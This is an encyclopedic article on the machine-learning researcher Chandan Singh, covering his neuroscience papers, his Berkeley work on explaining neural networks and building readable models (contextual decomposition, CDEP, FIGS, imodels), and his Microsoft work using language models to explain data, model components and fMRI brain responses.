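# Chandan Singh: career and research in interpretable machine learning

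## Education, employers and collaborators

Chandan Singh is a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft Research who works on interpretability, which means extracting knowledge from machine-learning models in a form people can understand and use. He earned his doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2022 under the statistician Bin Yu. Before that he studied neurons and brain connections, and since then he has mostly worked with large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and generate language.

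### What interpretability means

An interpretable model is one simple enough to read directly. An example is a formula that estimates a used car's price by starting from the price when new, then taking off a fixed percentage for each year of age and a little more for every 10,000 kilometres driven. A seller can work out the estimate on paper and see at once that the formula ignores rust.

The other option is a neural network that takes in the photographs, the text of the advertisement and the service history, and returns a price. This is a black-box model, which means that nobody can readily follow how it gets from these inputs to the predictions it produces. The seller could still run a second program that alters the mileage, measures how the estimate changes, and reports that the mileage lowered the price by 2,000 euros. That report is a post hoc explanation, an account of a model's behaviour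 produced after training.

The report may misdescribe the network, a problem that doesn't arise with the formula because the formula is itself the model. Researchers therefore ask how faithful an explanation is, meaning how closely it matches what the model computes. They also ask about simulatability, which is how well a reader can predict a model's outputs from its description alone. The car formula is highly simulatable, but a sentence about mileage is much less help in predicting the network's outputs, even if it is accurate, because it leaves out nearly everything else the network uses.

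Singh's doctoral thesis, *Useful interpretability for real-world machine learning* (2022), uses a definition he published in 2019 with Yu, Jamie Murdoch, Reza Abbasi-Asl and Karl Kumbier. The definition describes interpretable machine learning as extracting relevant knowledge from a model about relationships in the data or relationships the model has learned. The slides for his thesis talk, *Useful interpretations for machine learning in science & medicine*, list three things to check: predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (how well the explanation fits the model) and relevancy (whether the explanation helps a particular audience with a particular problem). All three matter, because even a perfectly faithful explanation of a network that misprices cars teaches a seller little about cars.

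An example in the same slides shows why the definition separates the data from the model. Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher who later became one of Singh's co-authors, worked on predicting which pneumonia patients would die. In the training data, patients with asthma had a lower risk of death. Asthma does not protect against pneumonia; a likely reason is that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more intensively. A model that learns this pattern describes the records correctly but would be dangerous to use when deciding whom to send home. If the model is readable, a doctor can spot the problem before anyone uses it.

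### Undergraduate research in neuroscience

In his thesis, Singh names William Levy, Yanjun Qi, Srini Turaga and Ben Arthur as mentors from his undergraduate years. Levy and Qi worked at the University of Virginia, and Singh's first paper with Levy lists the same affiliation for Singh.

That paper, Singh and Levy's *A consensus layer V pyramidal neuron can sustain interpulse-interval coding* (2017), concerns how a single neuron passes on information. Neurons send pulses of roughly equal height, so the information must be in the number of pulses or their timing. Singh and Levy studied a timing code, in which the length of the gap between pulses carries the information. In principle, no other code with equal pulses can carry more. They used a computer model of a large cell type in the brain's cortex that several laboratories already shared, and measured how long the model cell took to fire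 from rest under inputs of different strength.

Although the model's equations are highly nonlinear, the inverse of the firing time rose almost linearly with input strength for injected currents between 0.51 and 0.85 nanoamperes. Singh and Levy could then estimate the input from the firing time and calculate how much noise affected the estimate. The largest source of noise by far was the random arrival of signals from other cells. It produced more than 40 times as much variance in firing time as the random opening of the cell's own sodium channels at weak inputs, and more than 200 times as much at strong ones. Heat noise was negligible. Even with all this noise, each pulse carried about 3 bits of information, enough to distinguish eight equally likely input strengths. The figure stayed between 2.77 and 3.00 bits under three different assumptions about how often each strength occurs.

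These results come from a simulation over a narrow range of inputs. The two authors concede that this range looks modest for a cell that may wait more than 100 milliseconds between pulses in a living brain. A follow-up paper, *Linearization of excitatory synaptic integration at no extra cost* (Morel, Singh and Levy, 2018), found that a neuron does not need extra energy to add its inputs linearly.

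The work with Qi, a computer scientist, was closer to Singh's later research because its output was meant for people to read. In *A Constrained, Weighted-L1 Minimization Approach for Joint Discovery of Heterogeneous Neural Connectivity*, Singh, Wang and Qi (2017) set out to draw two maps of brain connections, one for people with autism and one for a control group. They used scans of 871 people at rest, taken with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows brain activity through changes in blood flow.

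The usual shortcut is to link any two brain regions whose activity rises and falls together. This produces false links, since two regions may both be following a third. Singh and colleagues instead estimated the inverse of the covariance matrix, known as the precision matrix. A zero in that matrix means (under the model's assumptions) that two regions are unrelated once the other regions are accounted for. They wrote each group's matrix as a sum,

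Ω⁽ⁱ⁾ = Ω_I⁽ⁱ⁾ + Ω_S,

where Ω_S holds the connections that both groups share and Ω_I⁽ⁱ⁾ holds those particular to group i. The method then looks for matrices that fit the data within a set tolerance while keeping the total size of the entries small, which pushes most entries to zero and leaves a sparse map. Each entry also carries a weight. Connections between distant regions, or between regions in different anatomical areas, cost more, because neuroscientists already know that such connections are rarer.

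The maps told the two groups apart with 58.6% accuracy, the best of the six methods compared. This was only a modest improvement on always guessing the larger group, which had 468 of the 871 members and would have given 53.7%. Three of the five rival methods did no better than that, and the closest rival reached 58.0%. The 58.6% was also the best result from a search over settings. In their appendix, Singh and colleagues list other studies that reached 66.8% and 69.5% on the same number of subjects. They do not consider the figures directly comparable, because most of those studies took very different approaches and did not produce a full map of connections. The results illustrate a question that runs through Singh's career, which is how much accuracy is lost in making a result readable.

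The differences between the two maps centred on four areas, including the precuneus and the basal ganglia. Singh and colleagues matched each area to earlier findings on autism and counted this as validation. The validation is fairly weak because they looked for the matches after they had the result.

With Turaga, Singh joined a larger team mapping the brain at a different scale. *A Deep Structured Learning Approach Towards Automating Connectome Reconstruction* (Funke, Tschopp and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that traces individual neurons through stacks of electron-microscope images. Singh is fifth of the seven authors and Turaga is last. Even a small circuit fills more images than people can trace by hand, but a tiny mistake by a tracing program can cause a serious error, because one wrong link between two touching cells merges them into one.

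Their method has a neural network estimate, for each pair of neighbouring points in the image, how strongly the two belong together. The new part lay in how they trained it. Take any two points u and v and consider every path between them. Each path is as strong as its weakest link, and the weakest link on the strongest path decides whether the program will join the two points. The training penalty is

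l(A) = Σ (δ(u,v) − A(u,v))²,

summed over all pairs, where A(u,v) is the strength of that deciding link and δ(u,v) is 1 if both points lie in the same neuron and 0 if they do not. The network thus pays heavily for the few errors that would fuse or split cells, and lightly for blemishes that change nothing. Funke and colleagues also found a way to compute the penalty in time proportional to n log n for n points, where an earlier version needed n² and had to make do with a sample of pairs. A second stage cuts the image into small fragments and merges them step by step, with no further training.

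On three datasets, two from fruit flies and one from mouse cortex, the method improved on the best earlier results by 27%, 15% and 250%. Most of the improvement came from the special penalty. In the mouse data, an earlier system and the new network without the penalty both made an error about every 1.4 micrometres along a neuron. Adding the penalty to the new network raised that distance to 4.8 micrometres.

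### Doctorate at Berkeley

Singh had moved to Berkeley by the time the autism paper appeared in 2017. On a homepage from his doctoral years, he tagged all four of his papers from 2017 and 2018 as neuroscience, but none of his later ones, which cover interpretability, data science and machine learning theory. Singh mentions reconnecting with Qi during his doctorate, and she visited Berkeley's statistics department from January to April 2020, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2025).

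Berkeley awarded Singh's doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science in spring 2022. Yu chaired the thesis committee. The other members were Srigokul Upadhyayula, whose laboratory studies living cells, and Trevor Darrell, a computer-vision researcher. Singh calls his time with Yu "a master class in tenacity, exploration, and diligence". He also credits her with the unusual range of his doctoral work, which covered single cells, cosmology, emergency medicine and the theory of neural networks. In the first months of the 2020 lockdown, the two worked together daily to forecast the pandemic in individual US counties.

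In his acknowledgments, Singh credits Murdoch, a fellow doctoral student, with introducing him to interpretability in his first years at Berkeley, and to the virtues of being annoyingly direct. They shared first authorship of the 2019 paper with the definition, and of another that year on explaining a neural network's individual predictions. Singh also credits Upadhyayula with teaching him care, and writes that he would sail across the Atlantic in a boat made of toothpicks if Upadhyayula had built it and called it safe.

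At the end of his doctorate, Singh was proudest of a project on distillation, which means fitting a smaller or simpler model with the help of what a larger one has learned. Singh credited Wooseok Ha, a postdoctoral researcher, with keeping the paper going through years of obstacles. Yan Shuo Tan, also a postdoctoral researcher, was Singh's collaborator on decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a short series of yes-or-no questions.

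The physician Aaron Kornblith brought medical problems to his work with Singh, taught him about medicine, and learned about machine learning in return. Singh recalls that Kornblith's blunt outsider's questions drew out assumptions Singh had not noticed he was making. The thesis slides list the two as lead authors on a study of decision rules for patients with abdominal injuries. The doctors who would use such a rule needed a readable model, short enough to apply at the bedside.

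Singh also worked for a summer at Amazon under the computer-vision researcher Pietro Perona, alongside Guha Balakrishnan and Luis Goncalves. At Pacmed, a medical AI company in Amsterdam, he worked with Giovanni Cinà and Michele Tonutti. Towards the end of his doctorate he joined Paige, a company that applies AI to images of tissue samples, where his colleagues included Chris Kanan. Much of his work with Kornblith was also in medicine.

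### Microsoft Research

Singh's first listed paper at Microsoft dates from September 2022, a few months after he completed his degree. Jianfeng Gao, who works on language processing and deep learning, co-authored most of the listed Microsoft papers. Singh's doctoral work had dealt with neural networks for particular scientific tasks and with small rule-based models. At Microsoft he began working with LLMs, both to explain how they work and to use them to explain other things.

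At Microsoft, Singh also returned to brain research. He wrote on an earlier version of his Microsoft page that since joining he had focused on using LLMs to understand how the human brain represents language. He does this with the laboratory of Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist then at the University of Texas at Austin. The lab records brain activity with fMRI, which also produced the scans for Singh's undergraduate autism paper. John Morris, a natural language processing researcher, joined Singh, Huth and Gao on a 2024 paper from this work.

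Two other colleagues are Michel Galley and Caruana, of the pneumonia example. Galley works on natural language processing and co-authored a 2023 paper about extracting information from clinical records. Caruana has long argued for models that doctors can read. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists both, with Gao and Jeevana Priya Inala, as co-authors of Singh's 2024 paper on rethinking interpretability for the age of LLMs.

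Singh has continued to publish with people he knew at Berkeley. Yu co-authored a late 2023 paper with him on steering the attention of LLMs, and Tan co-authored one presented in 2025. Singh's current Microsoft page lists eight students he helped supervise in 2023 and 2024. Several of them, including Eunji Kim, Yufan Zhuang and Qingru Zhang, were lead authors of papers with him. A paper from May 2026 still gives his affiliation as Microsoft Research.

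## Doctoral research: explaining neural networks and building simpler models

During his doctorate, Singh worked on post hoc explanations of neural networks and on readable models that could replace black boxes. Both lines of work start from *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), the paper that gave his definition of interpretability. It proposed that anyone choosing an interpretation method should check its predictive accuracy, descriptive accuracy and relevancy.

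### Three tests of an interpretation

Predictive accuracy requires more than a good average score. Singh writes that the test data must resemble the population of interest, since a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Errors may also be concentrated in one group of patients even when the average score is good. Descriptive accuracy is the paper's term for faithfulness. Relevancy depends on the audience. A patient, a biologist and a statistician may want different explanations of the same genetic model, though these should be consistent with each other.

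Predictive and descriptive accuracy often conflict. A short decision tree is easy to describe accurately but may predict badly on complicated data such as images, while a neural network may predict well but be hard to describe accurately. A post hoc explanation doesn't change the network's predictions, so it can only improve the accuracy or relevance of the description.

Descriptive accuracy is also hard to measure. Singh criticises showing a few hand-picked explanations that look reasonable, because such evidence is unfalsifiable. He prefers to test explanations by training a model on simulated data with a known pattern, giving people a task the explanation should help with, or using the explanation on a real problem. A later review, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023), cites the 2019 paper for the view that interpretations are specific to a domain, problem and audience.

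### Scoring phrases with contextual decomposition

Many earlier methods explained a prediction by giving each word or pixel its own score. This works poorly for a phrase like "not very good", where the meaning depends on how the words combine. Murdoch had already developed contextual decomposition, a method that scores whole phrases, for a type of network that reads text one word at a time. Singh, Murdoch and Yu extended the method to other networks, including those that classify images, in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions* (2018).

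Suppose we want the score of "very good" within the full phrase. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. At each layer i, the method splits the layer's output into two parts that add up to it: βᵢ, the part due to "very good", and γᵢ, the remainder. It carries both parts to the next layer, and the β from the last layer is the score.

Each type of layer needs its own rule for the split. Many layers multiply their input by weights W and add a constant b. The method multiplies the two parts separately and divides the constant in proportion to their sizes:

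βᵢ = Wβᵢ₋₁ + b · |Wβᵢ₋₁| / (|Wβᵢ₋₁| + |Wγᵢ₋₁|),

with the rest going to γᵢ. Another common step, called ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Here the rule is

βᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁), γᵢ = ReLU(βᵢ₋₁ + γᵢ₋₁) − ReLU(βᵢ₋₁).

In a made-up example, one unit of a network receives a weighted contribution of 3 from "very good" and −5 from "not", plus a constant of 0.8. The constant is split into 0.3 and 0.5, which gives β = 3.3 for "very good" and γ = −4.5 for "not". Their sum is −1.2, so ReLU sets the unit's output to 0. After ReLU, β is 3.3 and γ is −3.3. The decomposition shows that "very good" makes a positive contribution that "not" cancels, which we couldn't tell from the output alone.

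The two parts always add up to the network's output, but this doesn't show that the split is right, because other rules would also produce parts that add up to it. Singh and his co-authors changed their rules for the constant and for ReLU after the first version did badly on large image networks.

A simulation gives better evidence. The researchers generated data in which the outcome depended on a single known frequency, trained a network on it, and checked whether each method gave that frequency the highest score. To score frequencies, they used transformation importance (TRIM), which rewrites the network to take frequencies as its input. Contextual decomposition picked the wrong frequency in 0.4% of 500 simulated datasets, compared with 3.6% to 4.2% for three popular alternatives. The network was small and the pattern was simple, so the result may not carry over to large networks.

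### Building a hierarchy of phrases

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) selects which phrases in a sentence to show, because even a short sentence contains too many for a reader to look at. It starts by scoring every word alone and selects those with scores close to the highest. It then tries adding one neighbouring word to each selected group and ranks the enlarged groups by how much the addition raises the score. It repeats this until it has covered the whole sentence. For images, the method merges neighbouring patches in the same way.

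The result is a tree of phrases with a score at each step. For "not very good", "very" and "good" join into a strongly positive phrase, which turns negative when "not" is added. In one film review, a network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a later phrase, about failing to lift the film out of the ordinary, as negative. The tree showed that the network went wrong when it combined the two and the score turned positive, which a list of word scores would not have shown.

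Singh and his co-authors tested ACD on eleven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning class. Each student saw explanations from two networks and had to say which network was more accurate. One network was a copy of the other with some of its weights shuffled. The students made 36 comparisons, using ACD and three other methods on film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs.

On film reviews, students did better than chance only with ACD and with plain contextual decomposition, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. So the test doesn't show that the hierarchy itself helped with text. On digits, all the methods did about equally well. On photographs, only ACD beat chance, but its lead over the others was only suggestive (p-values between 0.07 and 0.15).

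The students also ranked the methods by how much each made them trust a prediction, and ACD ranked clearly highest on reviews and photographs. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers used only correct predictions for this part, and people can trust a wrong explanation.

The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls this line of work pioneering. It also describes a later method, which *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) lists as HEDGE. HEDGE starts from the whole text and divides it into smaller pieces. It works on any neural network and avoids the layer-by-layer mathematics.

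### Correcting a network through its explanations

If an explanation shows that a network relies on the wrong thing, we would like to fix the network. Laura Rieger, a visiting researcher, worked with Singh, Murdoch and Yu on a method for this, contextual decomposition explanation penalization (CDEP), in *Interpretations are useful* (2019). They presented it at a major machine-learning conference in 2020. CDEP adds a second term to the quantity that training minimises:

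θ̂ = argmin_θ [ −Σᵢ Σ_c y_{i,c} log f_θ(xᵢ)_c + λ Σᵢ Σ_S ‖β(x_{i,S}) − e_{i,S}‖₁ ].

Here θ is the network's weights. The first part is the usual penalty for wrong predictions, summed over training examples i and classes c. In the second part, S is a group of inputs, β is its contextual decomposition score (rescaled to between 0 and 1), and e is the score a person thinks the group should have. The number λ sets how much the explanations count.

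The main test used photographs of skin lesions. About half of the benign images showed a coloured patch on the skin, and none of the cancerous images did, so a network could learn that a patch means no cancer. The researchers located the patches automatically by their colour and set their target score to zero. This raised the F1 score from 0.67 to 0.73 on test images without patches. F1 combines the share of cancers the network finds with the share of its cancer predictions that are correct. It rose by the same amount on the full test set, where relying on patches should have helped.

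Leaving the images with patches out of training gave an F1 of only 0.57 on the images without patches. A rival method, which penalises the network's gradients, scored 0.45, but it needed so much memory that the researchers could not tune it properly, which makes that comparison less informative.

The improvement is also indirect evidence that the scores are faithful. If the scores were unrelated to how the network used the patches, pushing them to zero would probably not have helped.

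CDEP worked less well when the misleading signal was harder to separate from the useful one. In another experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in the training images, and the colours were inverted in the test images. Ordinary training gave 0.2% accuracy and CDEP gave 31.0%, which is better than the 10% expected from guessing but still poor. Singh also warns that if the person who sets the targets supplies wrong or biased explanations, the model will be wrong or biased too.

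### Distilling a network into wavelets

A network corrected with CDEP is still a black box. In the distillation project Singh was proudest of, *Adaptive wavelet distillation from neural networks through interpretations*, Ha, Singh and colleagues (2021) used a trained network to design a much simpler model to replace it.

A wavelet is a short wave-like shape. We can slide it along a signal, stretch it to different widths, and record how well it matches at each place. These match values, called coefficients, describe the whole signal. Researchers usually pick a wavelet from a standard catalogue. Adaptive wavelet distillation instead learns the shape by minimising

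L = R + V + η Σᵢ ‖a(Ψxᵢ)‖₁.

R measures how badly the coefficients reconstruct the original signals. V penalises large coefficients and shapes that aren't valid wavelets. In the last term, Ψxᵢ is the list of coefficients for signal i, and a gives each coefficient's importance to the network's prediction, as computed by TRIM. Minimising this term pushes most importance scores towards zero, so the method looks for a shape with which a few coefficients can account for what the network does. The scores here come from simple gradients, and the researchers left ACD for future work.

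One application was in cell biology. Cells take in material through small pits coated with the protein clathrin, and a second protein, auxilin, arrives only if the uptake succeeds. The researchers wanted to predict the auxilin signal from the clathrin signal. They kept the six largest coefficients at each of five widths and fitted a linear formula to these 30 numbers. The formula had an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.262 on 1,005 test events, compared with 0.237 for the network and 0.197 for a standard wavelet. It also ran more than 200 times faster.

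Singh reports that without the last term in the formula, the learned wavelet reached only 0.231, just below the network. The information from the network therefore seems to have put the simple model ahead. The learned wavelet detects a slow build-up of clathrin followed by a sharp drop, which matches what biologists know about the pits. Still, all of these models left about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

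The other application was estimating how much matter the universe contains, using simulated maps of its mass. The distilled wavelets served as filters for finding peaks in the maps. Their typical error was 1.029 × 10⁻², compared with 1.156 × 10⁻² for the network and 1.259 × 10⁻² for the best earlier filter.

This comparison may make the simple model look better than it is. Singh describes the peak-counting method as comparing each map with the ten simulated universes in the dataset and picking the nearest. That is easier than estimating a number without a fixed set of options, as the network apparently had to do. The earlier filters used the same method, so the improvement over them is more convincing.

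Some figures in the slides for the thesis talk, *Useful interpretations for machine learning in science & medicine*, differ from these. The slides give the cell-biology result as 0.263, a trivial difference. They label the cosmology errors as × 10⁻⁴, while the thesis and the paper both have × 10⁻². The slides must be wrong about these errors, because the network's R² of 0.92 would be almost exactly 1 if its errors were a hundred times smaller. They also give the number of parameters as fewer than 20, although the cell-biology formula uses 30 coefficients.

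### The case for starting with a simple model

Distillation still requires training a neural network first. Singh argues that, whenever possible, it is better to fit a simple model from the start than to explain a complex one afterwards. A person can understand a short set of rules completely, memorise it, and work out what would happen if an input changed.

He admits that simple models often predict too poorly on complex data, that large decision trees are unreadable, and that retraining a model on slightly different data can change its rules a lot. Rules that change this way may be fine for making predictions, but we shouldn't treat them as discoveries about the world.

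In much of his later doctoral work, Singh tried to make small models more accurate. Suppose a risk score gives one point for a fever and another point if a patient is both over 65 and coughing. A single decision tree needs five questions, because it must repeat the age and cough questions on both branches of the fever question. Two trees whose outputs we add need only three in total.

Tan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Interpretable Greedy-Tree Sums*, turned this idea into an algorithm called FIGS. At every step, FIGS calculates the residual r for each training example, which is the part of the outcome that the current trees fail to predict. It then considers adding a question at the end of any branch of any tree, or starting a new tree. For each option it computes

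Δ = Σ_all (r − r̄_all)² − Σ_left (r − r̄_left)² − Σ_right (r − r̄_right)²,

where "all" means the examples that reach the question, "left" and "right" are the two groups it creates, and r̄ is a group's average. FIGS adds only the question with the largest Δ, then recalculates the residuals and repeats until it reaches a set number of questions.

In a study of diabetes risk among 768 women, FIGS produced a model whose scores can be added by hand. For a woman under 29 with blood glucose above 166 and a body-mass index above 29, glucose contributed 0.55, body-mass index 0.26 and age nothing, for a total of 0.81. The model was about as accurate as a standard single tree, but it used fewer yes-or-no questions and each feature contributed separately.

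Across 15 datasets, FIGS beat the other rule-based methods on average when the models used very few questions. On two large datasets, FIGS with fewer than 15 questions beat a black-box random forest of 100 trees.

Singh wrote in his thesis that overfitting, where a model learns chance patterns in its training data, had not been a problem in the experiments, but his results on the diabetes data showed some overfitting. In the later, expanded paper, Tan and colleagues state that FIGS overfits when it has too many questions. Their remedy is to average many FIGS models, which makes the result much less readable.

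A second method deals with overfitting without adding any questions. When only a few training examples reach the end of a branch, their average is unreliable. Agarwal, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Shrinkage*, pull each prediction towards the averages higher up the tree:

f_λ(x) = ȳ₀ + Σ_l (ȳ_l − ȳ_{l−1}) / (1 + λ/N_{l−1}).

Here ȳ₀ is the average over all the data, ȳ_l is the average at step l down the branch, and N_{l−1} is the number of examples at the step before. Suppose 100 patients have an average risk of 10%, a branch of 20 has an average of 30%, and the branch ends with two patients who both fell ill. An ordinary tree would predict a 100% risk for the next patient who reaches that end. With λ = 10, shrinkage gives 10 + 20/1.1 + 70/1.5, or about 75%.

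The questions in the tree stay the same, so the tree is just as easy to read. For trees with 15 end points, shrinkage improved accuracy by an average of 6.2% on the classification datasets and did not noticeably hurt performance on any dataset that Singh and his co-authors tried.

### A clinical rule for abdominal injuries

Singh and Kornblith tested readable models on the decision of whether to give a child a CT scan after a blow to the torso. A few of these children have abdominal injuries that need urgent treatment. A CT scan can find the injuries, but the radiation carries a small cancer risk. PECARN, an American research network, had already developed a rule for identifying children who can safely skip the scan. The study examined that rule and compared it with alternatives.

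Applying the rule takes up to seven yes-or-no questions, beginning with visible injury to the abdominal wall, reduced consciousness and abdominal tenderness. A child is considered very low risk if all seven answers are "no". PECARN's data covered 12,044 children, of whom 203 needed urgent treatment. According to the counts in Singh's slides, the rule classified 5,034 children as very low risk, 6 of whom needed urgent treatment. It therefore flagged 97% of the children who needed urgent treatment (its sensitivity) and cleared 42.5% of the others (its specificity).

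The rule still performed well when the researchers tried it on 2,188 children from other hospitals. It flagged 60 of the 62 serious injuries and cleared 44% of the other children. The first three questions alone flagged the same 60. In the original data, however, the rule without its last four questions would have missed 11 more children, which Singh and his co-authors considered unacceptable.

The iterative random forest, a more complex model, shows why such checks matter. It flagged 98% of serious injuries in the data used to build it but only 71% in other children from the same study. FIGS learned the same rules as a standard tree here, so the researchers left it out. Tan and colleagues later reported that, on three sets of children's emergency data, FIGS and a variant for different patient groups had up to 20% higher specificity than standard trees at the same sensitivity.

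The study also tested a way to vet rules before collecting new data. Yu's group recommends checking whether a model's results survive reasonable changes to the data and modelling choices. Singh and his co-authors report that their ranking from these checks matched the ranking on the outside hospitals' data, but the evidence is mixed. The text describes a large drop in the standard decision tree's performance on the outside data, but the results table shows its sensitivity falling only from 95% to 94%. The outside data also had gaps, including follow-up based only on medical records. The researchers concluded that the PECARN rule needed a further study on new patients before doctors adopted it.

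### The imodels package

Published methods for readable models were often hard to find and compare because each had its own code, or none. Singh, Keyan Nasseri and others built imodels, a free Python software package, and published a paper on it in 2021. It offers rule lists, decision trees, simple formulas and other readable models through the same commands as scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning package. A user can replace a black-box model with a readable one by changing a few lines of code, then measure any loss in accuracy. The package includes FIGS and hierarchical shrinkage. By the time of the thesis, users had downloaded it more than 34,000 times. Singh later built on it with Aug-imodels, which uses language models to help train readable models.

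## Using language models to explain data, models and the brain

The methods Singh developed during his doctorate returned scores, wavelets or short trees, and a person had to put the findings into words. An LLM can suggest the words, but some of its suggestions will be wrong, so most of his methods at Microsoft test the LLM's proposals against data.

### Readable text models built with an LLM's help

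Small readable models tend to do badly on text because people can express the same thing in many ways. A decision tree that checks for "not good" in film reviews will miss a review that uses "dreary" instead. In *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training* (2023), Singh, Askari and colleagues used an LLM while fitting such models but not when making predictions, and called the results Aug-imodels.

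One version, Aug-Tree, starts like an ordinary decision tree, by finding the phrase that best separates positive from negative reviews, say "not good", and splitting the reviews by whether they contain it. It then prompts OpenAI's GPT-3 for 100 similar phrases, such as "bad", "poor" and "awful". Aug-Tree tries adding each phrase to the split and drops any that leaves positive and negative reviews more mixed than before.

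Suppose half of 100 reviews are negative, and Aug-Tree splits them into those that contain a phrase from a list and those that don't. A standard measure of mixing is 2np(1 − p) for a group of n reviews with a negative share p, added up over both groups. "Not good" occurs in ten reviews, nine of them negative, which gives a total of 46.4. "Poor" occurs in ten others, eight of them negative. Adding it to the list lowers the total to 43.9, so Aug-Tree keeps it. "Awful" occurs in another ten, but six of these are positive because the reviewers wrote things like "an awful lot of fun". Adding it raises the total to 46.6, so Aug-Tree drops it. The finished question is whether a review contains "not good" or "poor", which anyone can answer without an LLM.

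The other version, Aug-Linear, gives every phrase a number and adds the numbers up. It feeds each phrase separately into BERT, an older language model, which turns the phrase into a fixed-length list of numbers φ. The score of a review is

β + Σᵢ wᵀφ(xᵢ),

where the xᵢ are its phrases, w is one list of weights learned from the training data and β is a constant. A phrase contributes the same amount wherever it appears, so we can compute all the contributions once and store them in a dictionary. In one such dictionary, "not bad" has a positive value although "not" and "bad" each have a negative one.

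Aug-Linear can also score phrases that were not in its training data. When it was trained on single words and pairs, its scores for three-word phrases had a rank correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. The correlation was 0.49 for a simple phrase-counting model, even though that model's training data included three-word phrases.

Across four datasets, Aug-Linear averaged 87.7% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for the best competing interpretable model and 92.9% for a BERT model fine-tuned on each dataset. It also beat GPT-3, which averaged 64.5%, but GPT-3 was at a disadvantage because it answered without training examples, while Aug-Linear used the training data and a fine-tuned BERT. Aug-Tree was less accurate than the linear models on these datasets.

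A reader can check any prediction by adding up the dictionary entries for that review. Reading the whole model is much harder, since one of the film-review datasets contains more than 70,000 different word pairs. The dictionary also doesn't show why BERT placed a phrase where it did. Singh and colleagues point out that these models miss some complex interactions and need an LLM that works well on the subject.

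### Describing a dataset in a sentence

With Aug-imodels, the reader still has to work out what pattern the model found, whereas iPrompt, which Singh developed with John Morris, describes the pattern in a sentence. Given pairs of inputs and outputs, such as "2 5" with "7" and "3 1" with "4", it should return something like "Add the inputs".

Singh, Morris and colleagues (2022), in *iPrompt*, start by showing an LLM some of the pairs and having it complete a description. It might suggest "Combine the numbers", "Return the output", "Sum in order" and "Compute the output". They then look for the description s that maximises

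Σᵢ f(s, xᵢ, yᵢ),

where f is the log of the probability that the LLM gives to a text containing the description, the input xᵢ and the output yᵢ. An accurate description should make the correct outputs more probable. iPrompt keeps the best few candidates, cuts each off at a random point and has the LLM write new endings. "Sum in order" becomes "Sum" and then perhaps "Sum the numbers". The loop repeats until the score stops improving.

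The researchers tested iPrompt on tasks with known answers, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The top description was correct for 60% of the arithmetic tasks, and for 37% and 28% of two sets of language tasks. The figures for AutoPrompt, an earlier method that swaps individual words and often produces gibberish, were 13%, 7% and 8%. The test for correctness was lenient, since a description only had to contain a keyword such as "sum". One description for addition was "Create a function named 'sum'". But human raters also preferred iPrompt's descriptions.

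Descriptions found with GPT-J also helped other models. On arithmetic, GPT-3 was 62.1% accurate with these descriptions, 76.0% with the correct description and 28.4% with no description.

iPrompt fails when the LLM cannot do the task. On one set of language tasks, GPT-J produced the right output only 9% of the time even when it had the correct description. The score then says little about which description is right.

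In a test on scientific data, iPrompt compared chemicals that are toxic to a particular biological target with chemicals that are not, using Galactica, an LLM trained on scientific material. The top description mentioned toxicity in 67% of runs, and no description did when the researchers left out the data. The LLM saw the compounds' names, so it could draw on what it had already learned about them. The test therefore shows that iPrompt can recover a known difference, which is easier than finding a new one. With raw protein sequences, where the LLM had no names to use, the right keyword usually ranked much lower.

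### Describing what a model component responds to

Summarize and Score (SASC) explains part of a model instead of a dataset. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) defines a text module as any function that takes in text and returns a number. A module could be a single unit in a language model, or a formula that predicts how strongly a spot in the brain responds to a sentence. SASC needs only a module's inputs and outputs to explain it.

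The method first runs a large collection of three-word phrases through the module and takes the 50 with the highest outputs. An LLM then summarises random samples of 30 of these phrases into five candidate explanations. For one spot in the brain, the top phrases included "sliced cucumber", "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the explanation was "food preparation".

The LLM then writes 20 new sentences for each candidate, half of them related to the explanation and half unrelated. The explanation's score is

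E[f(Text⁺) − f(Text⁻)],

the average output for related sentences minus the average for unrelated ones, measured in standard deviations of the module's normal output. SASC returns the candidate with the highest score.

To test SASC, the researchers built 54 artificial modules, each designed to respond to a known topic. SASC recovered the topic 88% of the time. This fell to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection and to 68% when the researchers added noise to the outputs. Without the step that scores candidate explanations, the three figures were lower, at 75%, 54% and 46%. Some wrong answers were close, but SASC returned only "language" for a module that responded to ungrammatical text.

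SASC's explanations of BERT components scored higher than human-written ones in 61% of cases. This comparison favours SASC, because SASC uses the same score to choose its explanations. Singh and colleagues also checked whether explanations of the components most useful for a task were relevant to that task. They found that 96% were relevant for sorting news articles by topic, but only 35% for recognising emotions in tweets.

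SASC assumes that one short description is enough to explain a module. A module that responds to several unrelated things, or that depends on a long passage or a word's position, will get a partial explanation at best. SASC also describes only what produces the strongest responses, which reveals little about the rest of the module's behaviour.

### Testing explanations in new brain scans

Singh and his co-authors also ran SASC on models of 1,500 voxels, the small regions into which an fMRI scan divides the brain. The scans came from three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories. For each voxel, the researchers had fitted a formula that predicts its response from an LLM's internal representation of the words. A good SASC score mainly shows that the explanation fits this formula. The formula may not describe the brain accurately, and testing that requires scanning people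 again.

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories in language neuroscience*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) chose 17 well-predicted voxels in each of three people and generated an explanation of what each voxel responds to, such as food preparation or locations. They tested these explanations by having an LLM write stories in which each paragraph focused on one of them. The same people read the stories in the scanner, and the researchers compared each voxel's response to the paragraph written for it with its average response to the other paragraphs.

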